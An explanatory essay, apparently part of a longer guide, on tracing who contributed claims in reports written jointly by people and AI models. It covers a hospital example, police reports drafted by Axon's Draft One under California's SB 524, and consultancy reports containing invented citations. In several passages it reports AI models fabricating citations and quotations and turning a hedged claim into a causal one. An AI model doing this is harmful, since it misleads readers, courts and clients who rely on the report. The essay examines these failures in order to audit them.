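An auditor cannot rely on a search for changed words, because it would miss the change in what the comparison with other hospitals suggests. In V1 the sentence suggested that readmissions elsewhere had fallen alongside a checklist. In V3 the same sentence follows the word "reduced", so it suggests that checklists caused those declines.

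It took an edit from each contributor to produce the causal claim. The analyst removed the only competing explanation, and the model replaced "was associated with" with "reduced". The analyst wanted a shorter paragraph and then a smoother one, so nobody decided to claim a cause. But if the analyst noticed the new verb and agreed with it, then someone did decide to keep the claim, and "drifted" is the wrong word. The versions don't show whether that happened, so the auditor should ask the analyst.

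### Claims that rest on other claims

The recommendation's wording and substance are the analyst's, but it rests mainly on a causal claim that the analyst may never have meant to make. Counting how many claims came from the human and how many from the model would not reveal this problem.

The auditor can find such connections by asking how each claim would be affected if another were false. If readmissions had not fallen, the checklist could not have caused the fall. If the checklist did not cause it, the recommendation would lose its main reason, though the hospital might still want the checklist because it is cheap or because patients like it. The recommendation also depends on the other wards resembling these three, an assumption that appears in none of the versions.

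The auditor could then look for wards that had no checklist but where staffing rose by a similar amount. If readmissions also fell by three percentage points there, the hospital's figures would give it little reason to extend the checklist.

### Would the claim have appeared anyway?

In a *counterfactual test* of contribution, an auditor checks whether the claim would be in the report if one contributor had acted differently. The auditor can partly run this test on the model by giving it V2 with the same request 20 times, then doing the same with the staffing clause restored. Suppose the model writes "reduced" or something equally causal in 14 of the 20 runs without the clause and 4 of the 20 with it. This would suggest that the analyst's cut made the causal wording much more likely, but that the model could still have polished the paragraph without using such wording. The test works best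 with the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

Nobody can rerun the analyst, but the analyst's older reports may show whether they tend to write "reduced" on similar evidence. Causal wording like this is common. In *Causal Language in Observational Studies*, a classifier found a causal claim in 31 per cent of 81,132 conclusions.

The test fails when either contributor would have made the claim without the other. Suppose the analyst had been about to write "reduced" when the model's version arrived. Removing either the model's edit or the analyst's intention alone would leave the claim in place, so the test implies that neither mattered. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes the same problem with moving agents. When two agents accelerate towards a third from opposite sides, its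 measure assigns each of them zero responsibility for leaving the third no way out.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by letting other facts change as well. They define a contributor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contributor. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Someone who did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

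These degrees need not add up to 100 per cent. They total 600 per cent in the close vote and about 183 per cent in the unanimous one. The table applies the definition to the unqualified causal claim in three possible histories of the hospital report.

| History | Analyst | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim needed both the analyst's cut and the model's new verb | 1 | 1 | 200% |
| Both made the claim at once, and either would have been enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
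| The model made it first, and the analyst would otherwise have done so | 0 | 1/2 | 50% |

The last row follows Chockler and Halpern's example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle and never miss. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw is not a cause, but Suzy's degree of responsibility is only 1/2, because the bottle would have survived without her throw only if Billy had not thrown either. Chockler and Halpern note that her degree rises to 1 if we may imagine Billy missing, so the result depends on which alternatives the auditor considers reasonable.

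An organisation could make the shares add up by using the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. But in this example it would give the analyst and the model half each in all three rows, so a reader who saw "50 per cent human, 50 per cent model" would not learn whether the claim had needed both or only one. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object instead that methods based on Shapley values or actual causation tend to place too much blame on whoever contributed most. Their framework also considers what each party could be expected to know.

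Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate *degree of blame*, the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting. Suppose the analyst thought there was a 10 per cent chance that later polishing would turn the claim of association into a causal claim. The degree of blame for cutting the clause would be 0.1 × 1, or 0.1, even though the degree of responsibility turned out to be 1. If a careful analyst would have put the chance at 50 per cent, someone could argue for 0.5 instead. It is unclear what beliefs to enter for the model.

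### Different ways of splitting claims

If an auditor had treated "A discharge checklist reduced readmissions from 18% to 15% on three wards" as one claim, they would have credited the model with the analyst's figures, because V3 is the first version that entails the whole claim. Only one of the three claims in the final version would then count as human, compared with three of five in the table. A percentage of human claims means little unless the auditor states how they split the text.

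People often divide the same text into different claims. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three annotators agreed on the set of claims in only 65 of 100 sentences. In *ClaimPT* (2026), which covers Portuguese news articles, both annotators marked about a third of the passages that either marked as claims. Agreement was much better in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), where annotators gave the same number of claims per sentence in 93 per cent of shared cases. That project tied claims to named scientific entities, such as a particular method, which may have made the boundaries clearer.

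Splitting is still worthwhile, because people who judge a whole passage tend to overlook a single bad claim. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful to their sources. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But in two of the collections, the labels matched the average quality of the sentences better than they matched this rule, whichever of five models judged the sentences. Results were mixed in the other two. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The same tendency appeared within sentences when Zhang and colleagues divided them into smaller claims. A reviewer who finds the hospital's figures correct might similarly approve the whole sentence,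 including "reduced".

Each part of a split sentence needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved fact-checking when the evidence matched each smaller claim, but could have no effect or do harm when the evidence was coarse and the labels unreliable. In the hospital report, a link to the readmissions data would support the figures but not the claim about their cause, so the auditor should attach it only to the figures.

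### Disagreement between coders

Two coders (the people or programs that assign the labels) may agree on the list of claims but disagree about what happened to each one. One might record the causal claim as unchanged in V2 because its wording stayed the same, while the other might record it as stronger because it lost its caveat.

Liao and colleagues measured such disagreement by having models repeat the claim tracking for 762 claims. Two other models gave the same status as the original model for 73 and 81 per cent of the claims, and the original model matched its own earlier statuses for 87 per cent. Most disagreements were between "weakened" and "retracted". The two PhD students who checked revisions against the full papers agreed on 78 per cent of the statuses, so using people would not remove the disagreement.

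Labelling the conversation is no easier. In *CoWriter* (2026), two PhD students and a model labelled 118 messages from writing sessions by activity and by how the writer engaged with the model. Agreement between the students and the model averaged 0.54, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Two people should therefore label the most important claims separately, and the audit should report any disagreement they can't resolve. For the hospital report, a reader would learn more from "one coder considered the claim stronger from V2, the other from V3" than from a compromise label.

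### Entailment errors

An auditor may want a program to find the earliest version that entails each claim, but the causal claim is difficult for such programs. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models clinical results without a comparison group, along with statements such as "the treatment was effective". The models averaged 25 per cent across these and three other kinds of reasoning problem. They averaged 92 per cent on questions about the rules needed to solve the problems, including the rule that results without a comparison group don't prove a treatment effective. A program with this weakness might classify the causal claim as entailed by V0 and label the claim human.

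The 25 per cent may make the models look worse than they were. The expected answer to the causal problems was that the results contradicted the statement. But a treatment can be effective even if a study lacks a comparison group, so "neutral" seems a better answer by the paper's definitions. A model that chose it would presumably have been marked wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

Smaller programs built to test entailment can wrongly classify a claim as supported or contradicted when the evidence is insufficient. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested one on 1,025 claims without enough evidence either way, and it made this error on 978 of them. The study's method compared only the scores for "supported" and "contradicted", so a tiny difference between them could decide the verdict even when the program gave "neutral" a probability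 of 97 per cent. Large language models were 79 to 84 per cent accurate on the same clinical dataset, compared with 27 per cent for the smaller program.

Another common error is to treat a report of something as proof that it happened. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found this error in both entailment programs and language models. "Other hospitals report similar gains" does not entail that they made those gains, and a later version that dropped "report" would make a stronger claim.

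### Missing versions

If a version is missing, an auditor following the procedure tends to credit its contents to whoever made the next surviving version. The table shows what the auditor would wrongly conclude in each case.

| Missing version | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| V0 | The model supplied the figures |
| V1 | The analyst supplied the comparison with other hospitals |
| V2 | The model removed the staffing clause and made the causal claim alone |
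| V3 | The analyst changed "was associated with" to "reduced" |

Gaps like these are common even in careful records. Xiao used Reactant to trace the words "faster editing" in the paper about the tool. The passage began as an argument for letting writers keep their own editor. One request added a published system as an example, another corrected the citation, and a third replaced the system's description with a general statement about earlier findings. Reactant saved 25 versions between the first draft and the end of the trace, and 11 of them had no recorded request.

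The record may also begin too late. The analyst could have pasted V0 from an earlier chat, so a model might have written even the notes. Amin and colleagues show that no method can solve this problem from the transcript alone. Suppose the analyst's true contribution is 100 per cent if they wrote the notes and 0 per cent if a model did. The transcript is identical in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 50 per cent is wrong by 50 points either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the cases. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a record of when the analyst opened the readmissions data.

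### A real essay with 26 saved versions

Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, kept unusually good records while writing an article with Claude about comment letters to the US financial regulator. He describes them in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay with the same title as Schnell's paper. After Claude's first draft, they saved a frozen copy each time the text passed from one to the other, 26 in all. Zach dictated most of his instructions, and the frozen copies include the ones he left in the draft.

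Claude typed about 72 per cent of the words in the finished article, Zach 26 per cent and an outside editor 2 per cent. Zach and Claude then counted 83 substantive changes and recorded who caused each one. They attributed 87 per cent of the changes to people, including 84 per cent to Zach, and the other 11 changes to Claude.

One change began when Zach noticed that letters the article attributed to chief executives did not mention that title. Claude found that the titles came from the form people used to submit the letters, and rewrote the example around this. Without being asked, it then found two more people whose letters lacked the credentials the article gave them, and replaced them. Zach raised the objection and Claude found the explanation, so an audit of claims would probably label the new example hybrid.

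Zach considers the share of changes a better measure of human influence than the share of words, and it does give him credit for directing passages that Claude typed. But he and Claude did the coding, and he mentions no independent check. The count also starts after the first draft, which still supplies 24 per cent of the words. If Claude introduced a claim in that draft and nobody changed it, the claim would not appear among the 83 changes.

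In the hospital report, this method would miss the comparison with other hospitals, which the model introduced in V1 and nobody edited. It might also count all three later changes as human-caused, since the analyst made two of them and requested the polish that led to "reduced". The paragraph would then score 100 per cent, although nobody had chosen its main conclusion. To avoid this, a coder could check whether the person requested the particular change or only a general edit.

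### Choosing what to audit

Tracing every claim in a long report would take too much time, so an auditor should start with the claims that decisions rest on, which can be found by working back from the recommendations. In the hospital paragraph, the recommendation that "all wards should use the checklist" rests directly on the word "reduced".

The next claims to check are those whose strength changed between the first version and the last. A search for causal verbs, lost hedges and altered numbers will find many of these, but would miss the changed meaning of "similar gains". Sections that interpret results deserve more attention than those that describe methods, because Liao and colleagues found that models' changes to claims were concentrated where authors took a position. When GPT-6-astra was asked to make paragraphs withstand peer review, it retracted at least one claim in about 40 per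 cent of the paragraphs that analysed results.

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, of which 25 support its recommendations and 30 changed strength, with 10 in both groups. The auditor would trace the 45 claims that fall in at least one group. At ten minutes each, that would take seven and a half hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 200.

If time remains, the auditor can check a random sample of the other 155 claims. Finding no faults in a sample of 20 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 20 of the 155 claims were faulty, the sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

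## Police reports drafted by AI

The audit of the hospital paragraph was possible because the analyst had saved every version. Since January 2026, California law has required police to save the model's first draft of any report they write with AI.

Zur's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, quotes the state's public defenders as saying that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges, without investigating for themselves. Public defenders oppose prosecutors in court and may exaggerate, but a wrong claim in a police report can clearly do more harm than one in a clinic report.

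### How Draft One works

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio goes to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. The officer chooses one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. Draft One then suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can add them by typing or speaking. A language model turns this material into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words.

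The model drafts from audio alone, so it cannot include a detail such as a driver's bloodshot eyes unless somebody mentioned it. If the audio lacks information the narrative needs, the draft contains a placeholder marked INSERT, and the officer cannot submit the report until they have removed every placeholder. After editing, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Agencies can change the wording of this statement.

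Axon also offers optional safeguards to make officers read the drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must remove. Another requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words.

The second safeguard is a poor test of whether an officer has checked the claims, because filling in placeholders and moving words around both count as changes. In a 400-word draft, an officer could meet a 10 per cent minimum by typing 40 words into the placeholders and changing nothing else. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) shows how small a serious error can be. A suspect who "reached toward" his waistband made an ambiguous movement, while one who reached into it may have been going for a gun. The same essay describes a much more obvious error from Heber City, Utah, where a draft said the officer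 had turned into a frog after a television played *The Princess and the Frog* during a police call.

### The dispute over missing drafts

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and records from police agencies. It found that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers whose agencies used another company's records system copied the finished text into that system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser window. If a report contained a false statement, there was no record of whether the model or the officer had introduced it. An Axon product manager had told a panel that the company chose not to keep drafts because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

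According to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (2025), Axon replied that the software logged each use of Draft One and that police had never kept the interim edits of ordinary reports either.

The first part of the reply is true, but the logs contained very little. They recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. They were also hard to search. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports they had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its officers had to mention Draft One in the text, so staff could search for the name, as EFF explains in its guide to requesting such records.

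The comparison with ordinary reports is weaker. When an officer writes alone, every discarded draft is the officer's own work, so losing the drafts does not obscure who contributed a claim. An AI draft is the only direct record of what the model contributed. EFF similarly argues that the draft and the edited report are two records from two parties. Running the audio through Draft One again would not reliably recover the lost draft.

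EFF overstates its case, however, when it concludes that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. An auditor with the footage could still check whether a driver had admitted to drinking, which probably matters more to the driver than who typed the sentence. But the auditor could not find out who was responsible for an error, or how many errors officers had corrected before signing. EFF writes in a later review of the year that, as a result, an officer whose testimony contradicted their report could blame the AI, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

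### What California's law requires

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws. For any report that an officer produces wholly or partly with AI, it sets four main requirements:

- The report has to name every AI program used and state, on each page or in the body of the text, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
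- The officer who prepared the report has to sign it, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency has to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- The agency has to keep an audit trail for the same period, identifying at least who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report.

The law does not require anyone to mark which passages the officer wrote and which the model wrote. When the governor signed it, EFF wrote that the saved draft would let judges and defence lawyers readily see who had written which portions. They can partly work this out, but only if they obtain both versions and compare them, and the law has no rule about who may see the draft.

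An earlier version of the bill seems to have required more than the final text. The public defenders' letter of support describes an audit trail that also names anyone who changed the report, which the final text does not require. In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, the president of PORAC, a police union group, says the original bill would have made agencies keep every draft and interim version. PORAC had lobbied for the changes to the bill.

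PORAC also objected that a notice on every page would make reports look unreliable even if the officer had used AI only for grammar, and that the law might cover ordinary spell-checkers. The enacted definition largely excludes spell-checkers, because it applies to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. But it may be too narrow, because it does not clearly cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks for a report.

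Under another provision, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. If the draft described a driver as calm and the signed report described him as aggressive, a defence lawyer could ask about the change, but presumably could not present "calm" as the officer's earlier account. This seems fair, because the officer may have rejected the word as soon as they read it.

Utah had passed SB 180 a few months earlier, and it took effect in May 2025. The table compares California's law with the text of SB 180 in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

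| | California SB 524 | Utah SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | Required, with the name of each program | Required |
| Officer's certification | Reviewed the report, and the facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Identifies the user and the footage | No requirement |
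| Records covered | Reports drafted from camera recordings or dictation | Any police record created partly or wholly with generative AI |

Utah's law therefore covers more documents but gives an auditor less information. A Utah agency could comply and still have no evidence of what the model wrote.

In 2026 Utah's Senate voted 28–0 for another bill, SB 205, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that it ended in March without passing the House. One version, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish which safeguards they required, which they did not use and which they let officers bypass. A defence lawyer could have learned from this whether an agency planted errors in its drafts or required a minimum amount of editing, but not where a particular claim came from.

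### What Draft One keeps now

EFF had warned that Draft One, as Axon then designed it, could not comply with SB 524. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025, just before the law took effect, that lets American agencies save the original draft, the text the officer sees before inserting it into the report. Administrators can search saved drafts by officer, recording or report and download them as plain text. The audit trail records every download and deletion. The software can also now produce a list of Draft One's use across an agency, a capability EFF had found missing in 2025.

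The setting that saves drafts is off by default, so an agency in California has to turn it on. A second setting deletes each draft along with the footage it came from. An agency that keeps its reports longer than its footage would break California's rule if it used that setting, and Axon advises such agencies to leave it off. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case also deletes the draft, unless someone downloads a copy first.

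Draft One still does not save the officer's later edits. It also doesn't save what the officer typed or dictated before the model wrote the draft, although the audit trail shows whether the officer supplied anything. The missing input matters because SB 524 defines a first draft as a text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", while a draft from Axon's software can contain claims the officer supplied. Suppose a saved draft states that a suspect reached toward his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. The officer may have supplied the claim, or the model may have made it up. An auditor would need the prompt to tell which, as with the model's forecast for the clinic.

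Axon's guide does not explain which draft the software saves if an officer generates several. It refers to a single original draft, but an officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, add details, or discard the draft and try again. An auditor should ask which draft the agency has, because the first version may differ from the one the officer edited.

### What a defence lawyer can reconstruct

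A lawyer who has the first draft, the signed report and the footage can trace the origin of many of the report's claims. The table shows hypothetical examples from a drink-driving case.

| First draft | Signed report | Likely origin | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He said he had drunk two beers" (on the recording) | Unchanged | The model took it from the transcript | Whether the officer also remembered it |
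| "He admitted speeding" (the recording has only "yeah") | Unchanged | The model interpreted the answer, unless the officer had typed this in | Whether the officer noticed the interpretation |
| INSERT: signs of intoxication | "His speech was slurred" | Someone added it after the draft | Who added it, and when |
| "He was cooperative" | Missing | Someone removed it | Why |

The second row shows the kind of error that worries EFF, which asks whether the model might mistake a "yeah" that only means "I'm listening" for a confession. The lawyer can use the saved draft to show that the claim was there before the officer began editing. If the draft had not been saved, the officer might be unable to say whether they or the model had made the mistake.

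The two versions do not show the order of the edits. It could matter a great deal whether the officer added "his speech was slurred" before or after learning the result of a breath test. An officer who already knew the driver was over the limit might remember the speech as more slurred than it was. A full event log would give the time of the edit. It would also show whether the officer or a supervisor made it, which the public defenders thought the audit trail would record.

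Comparing the two versions also can't show whether the draft changed what the officer remembers. The officer reads the model's account of the incident before confirming that the report matches their recollection, and the memory experiments showed that people can mistake a model's ideas for their own. Those experiments didn't involve police officers or real incidents, so the size of this risk is unknown.

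The best evidence of an officer's own memory would be an account given before the officer saw the draft. Draft One collects such an account when an officer dictates details, but does not store it. Even that account would not be completely independent, because the officer gives it while looking at the software's suggestions. Anything the officer says aloud at the scene is better evidence than the dictation, because it stays in the footage. Axon already encourages officers to describe what they see while recording, though it does so to improve the drafts.

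### What saved drafts could show about accuracy

With saved drafts, an auditor could also measure how well officers correct the model. Suppose an auditor checks 100 drafts against the footage and finds 40 errors, 10 of which are still in the signed reports. The officers have corrected 75 per cent of the model's errors. An auditor who checked only the signed reports would find just the 10 remaining errors and could not tell whether the model or the officers had made them.

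No study of this kind appears to be public. *draft one*, a collection of Techdirt articles by Cushing, Maass and Masnick, criticises Axon for promoting Draft One as easier for officers when nothing suggests that it improves reports. The frog in Heber City shows that the tool can make errors, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

A large set of drafts could also reveal bias that can't be seen in any one report. Axon makes Tasers as well as body cameras, and Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that such companies have an interest in how reports describe their products. An auditor could test whether this incentive affects the drafts by checking whether they leave out Taser problems that are audible on the recordings.

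Comparing drafts may become more important if Axon makes them sound more like the officers who use them. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a planned feature that would learn each agency's style from its officers' usual edits. Officers would then have less to correct, but readers would find it harder to guess from the wording of a signed report which parts the model had written.

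### Two rulings in Arizona

In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, made two decisions about probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person under arrest had committed a crime. In both, the unclear origin of a report affected the outcome.

In the first case, a state trooper stopped a man driving at about 100 miles an hour and arrested him for drink-driving. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and all six signs of intoxication in a roadside test. According to a note at the end of the report, Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, had helped to generate the text, and all the facts came from the officer's account (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). Judge Fenzel found that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written some or all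 of the allegations, so he could not find probable cause and released the driver.

His order did not end the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). A representative of the trooper's department told ABC News that troopers must check every draft against the footage and that a supervisor must review the report. If the trooper followed those rules, the facts were probably well supported even if the model chose every word. But the note on the report did not mention these checks, and its assurance about the facts was too general to show what the model had contributed to any of them.

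The second case involved Draft One. Police in Gilbert had arrested a woman after she allegedly held a knife in front of a relative's face during a family dispute. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), he lacked information about whether the relative had reasonably feared immediate injury, so that finding did not depend on the use of AI. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report revealed so little about how much AI had contributed. Draft One is off by default for felonies and any incident that ends in an arrest, so the department had presumably changed those settings.

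These are early decisions by one commissioner, and other courts don't have to follow them, but they suggest that a signature and a general notice may not satisfy a court that wants to know what the model contributed. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has avoided the question by refusing any police narrative written with AI.

Maricopa County's prosecutors have instead tried to write a better notice. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) describes an email, dated 10 November, that their office sent to police agencies. In it, the prosecutors admitted that they did not know exactly what judges expected, and offered standard wording. Officers would declare that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that every fact came from their own investigation.

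That wording does not fit Draft One, which writes the first version of a report and selects which parts of the recording to include. The wording could be accurate for an officer who wrote a report and then had a model tidy it. An officer who added the standard notice to a Draft One report could be signing a false account of how the report was written, and a saved first draft would let a defence lawyer prove that the account was false.

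## Who answers for a jointly written report

California's law on AI-written police reports requires an officer's signature, a notice of AI use and a saved first draft. Each requirement holds someone accountable in a different way for a report that a person and a model wrote together. Most organisations outside policing rely on only one or two of them.

### Signing, disclosing and keeping records

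With *sign-off*, a named person formally accepts responsibility for everything in a report, including whatever the model contributed. Ministers and chief executives have long signed documents that their staff drafted. The advantage of sign-off is that nobody has to work out where a claim came from before holding someone responsible for it. If the clinic's report wrongly credits the text reminders, the analyst who signed it has to answer for the mistake, even if the model suggested it. This gives the analyst a reason to check the report before signing. But a signature doesn't show how much time the signer spent on the report.

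*Disclosure* means telling readers that the writers used AI. This is fair to readers, who can then decide how much to check. Someone who knows that a model summarised a court case might look up the judgment, for example. But scientific authors mostly disclose the milder uses of AI, and the judge in Arizona could not tell from a general notice which allegations a model had written. A writer may also use the notice as an excuse to leave the duty of checking to the reader.

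*Retention* means keeping a record that someone can examine later, such as a provenance log or a first draft. A record can settle a dispute that would otherwise depend on what a writer remembers or is willing to admit, and it can clear a writer of blame as well as assign it. But keeping a record does not by itself prevent errors. Most records will never be read, and even a complete one does not show whether a claim is true.

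### Five consultancy cases

Consultancies sell reports under their own names, which makes them a good test of sign-off. The table summarises five cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Report | What was wrong | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, for the Australian government | Nonexistent publications and an invented quotation from a judge | A university researcher | A corrected report and a partial refund |
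| Deloitte, for Newfoundland and Labrador | Nonexistent papers, some credited to real researchers | A local news outlet | Corrected citations |
| KPMG, on AI and customer service | False accounts of how organisations used AI | GPTZero | KPMG withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | Unsupported claims and a few invented citations | GPTZero | PwC updated some citations |
| Accenture and IE University, on agriculture | Unsupported claims and faulty citations | GPTZero | Accenture promised a corrected version |

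The Australian case is the best documented. The government had paid Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Nine involved broken links in the footnotes. The report also cited a book that did not exist, but a check for broken links could not catch this because the reference had no link.

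Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the problem after publication. The report attributed a book to a professor at his university, but Rudge had never heard of the book, as Paoli reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025). Journalists then found that the report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

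Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. After finishing the review, the team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte attributed the faulty citations to the AI tools but did not explain the invented quotation, which was supposedly from the same court case.

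Deloitte's disclosure came late and, though it may have been accurate, drew readers' attention to the wrong use of AI. The corrected report named an AI tool that the team had used for "traceability and documentation gaps" (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte's letter indicates that this was the tool the government had approved for analysing computer code, not the ones that had produced the faulty citations. Rudge took the disclosure as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations.

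Tadros and Karp also cite an unnamed source who said that Deloitte's internal review had blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, although the human error could have been a failure to catch a model's mistakes.

The government responded by asking for a stronger sign-off. A senior official told Deloitte, "I expect your personal assurance" that someone would verify the corrected report, and the department's staff checked the report's references one by one. Deloitte eventually refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

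The Canadian report, a 526-page plan for health staffing, cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. One of the researchers it cited had worked with only three of her six supposed coauthors, as Paoli reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025). Deloitte stood by the report's recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

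In the other three cases, the findings came from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and checking citations, so it benefits from publicity about such errors. Its findings about sources are still fairly reliable, because anyone can look up a citation. The *Financial Times* also verified the errors in the KPMG report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, and in the PwC reports, according to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero's estimates of how much of each report AI wrote deserve less trust, because they come from a detector.

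GPTZero's totals also depend on its definition of a "hallucinated" citation, which includes real publications with altered titles or authors. GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture, but two of those papers were not official company publications. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) cautions that the count does not mean 31 studies were nonexistent.

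The Accenture case shows most clearly why records matter. Accenture said its review of the agriculture report had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. Drafts and chat histories could have supported or contradicted its account. Without them, outsiders have to decide whether to trust Accenture, which is protecting its reputation, or the company that sells the detector. Outsiders lack the same records in the KPMG case, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

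### Why invented citations are the easy case

A reader can often test a suspicious citation in minutes by searching for its title. The reader does not need to know how the writers produced the report, and the result is hard to dispute. It is much harder to test whether a real source supports the claim attached to it.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 citations in the KPMG report and matched 33 to a likely source. It judged that 12 of these sources fully supported the report's claims, 7 partly supported them and 14 did not support them. It accepted only five of the 45 citations as accurate, and just one of those five had a source that fully supported its claim. The other 28 matched citations had wrong titles or other details, but 11 of their sources fully supported the claims. The numbers are small and the judgements are GPTZero's own, but an accurate citation clearly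 did not guarantee a supported claim.

Many of the KPMG errors exaggerated something real. The report said a Dutch telecoms company used AI agents, but the "agents" in the source were people. It also said the health service in Greater Manchester had AI agents that assessed patients and predicted readmissions. According to Futurism's *Insulting Firm*, that claim seems to have come from a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

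A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only four invented citations in the four PwC reports, but many more unsupported claims. One report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million, but the cited source gives 3.58 million. The higher figure seems to be the number of electric cars sold. Another report claimed that four governments were using a PwC method called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages mentioned it. GPTZero concedes that the claim might be partly true if the name also covered an older PwC survey in Australia. Someone at PwC could presumably settle this, but according to AInauten's *Top Consulting Group PwC Caught Using AI on “Thought Leadership” Report*, the company described its correction only as an update to a limited number of citations.

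A reader could find these errors by checking the sources, which contradicted the claims or did not mention them. The strengthened claim in the hospital paragraph would be harder to catch, because the figures are correct and a reader would need an earlier version to see that the claim about their cause had been weaker.

Sometimes the weaker claim still appears elsewhere in the same document. EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty schemes in May 2026, after GPTZero found that 16 of its 27 citations were to nonexistent sources, according to Raconteur. The report's summary valued all loyalty points at more than US$200 billion and estimated that customers had left 30 to 50 per cent of them unused. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion, as AB Magazine points out. A reader could notice this contradiction without checking any sources.

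Because invented citations are easy to identify, correcting them can make a report look sounder than it is. Deloitte insisted that its changes to the Australian report did not affect the findings or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review relied on interviews, documents and an analysis of computer code. But *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* describes how Rudge noticed that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with several real ones. He concluded that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

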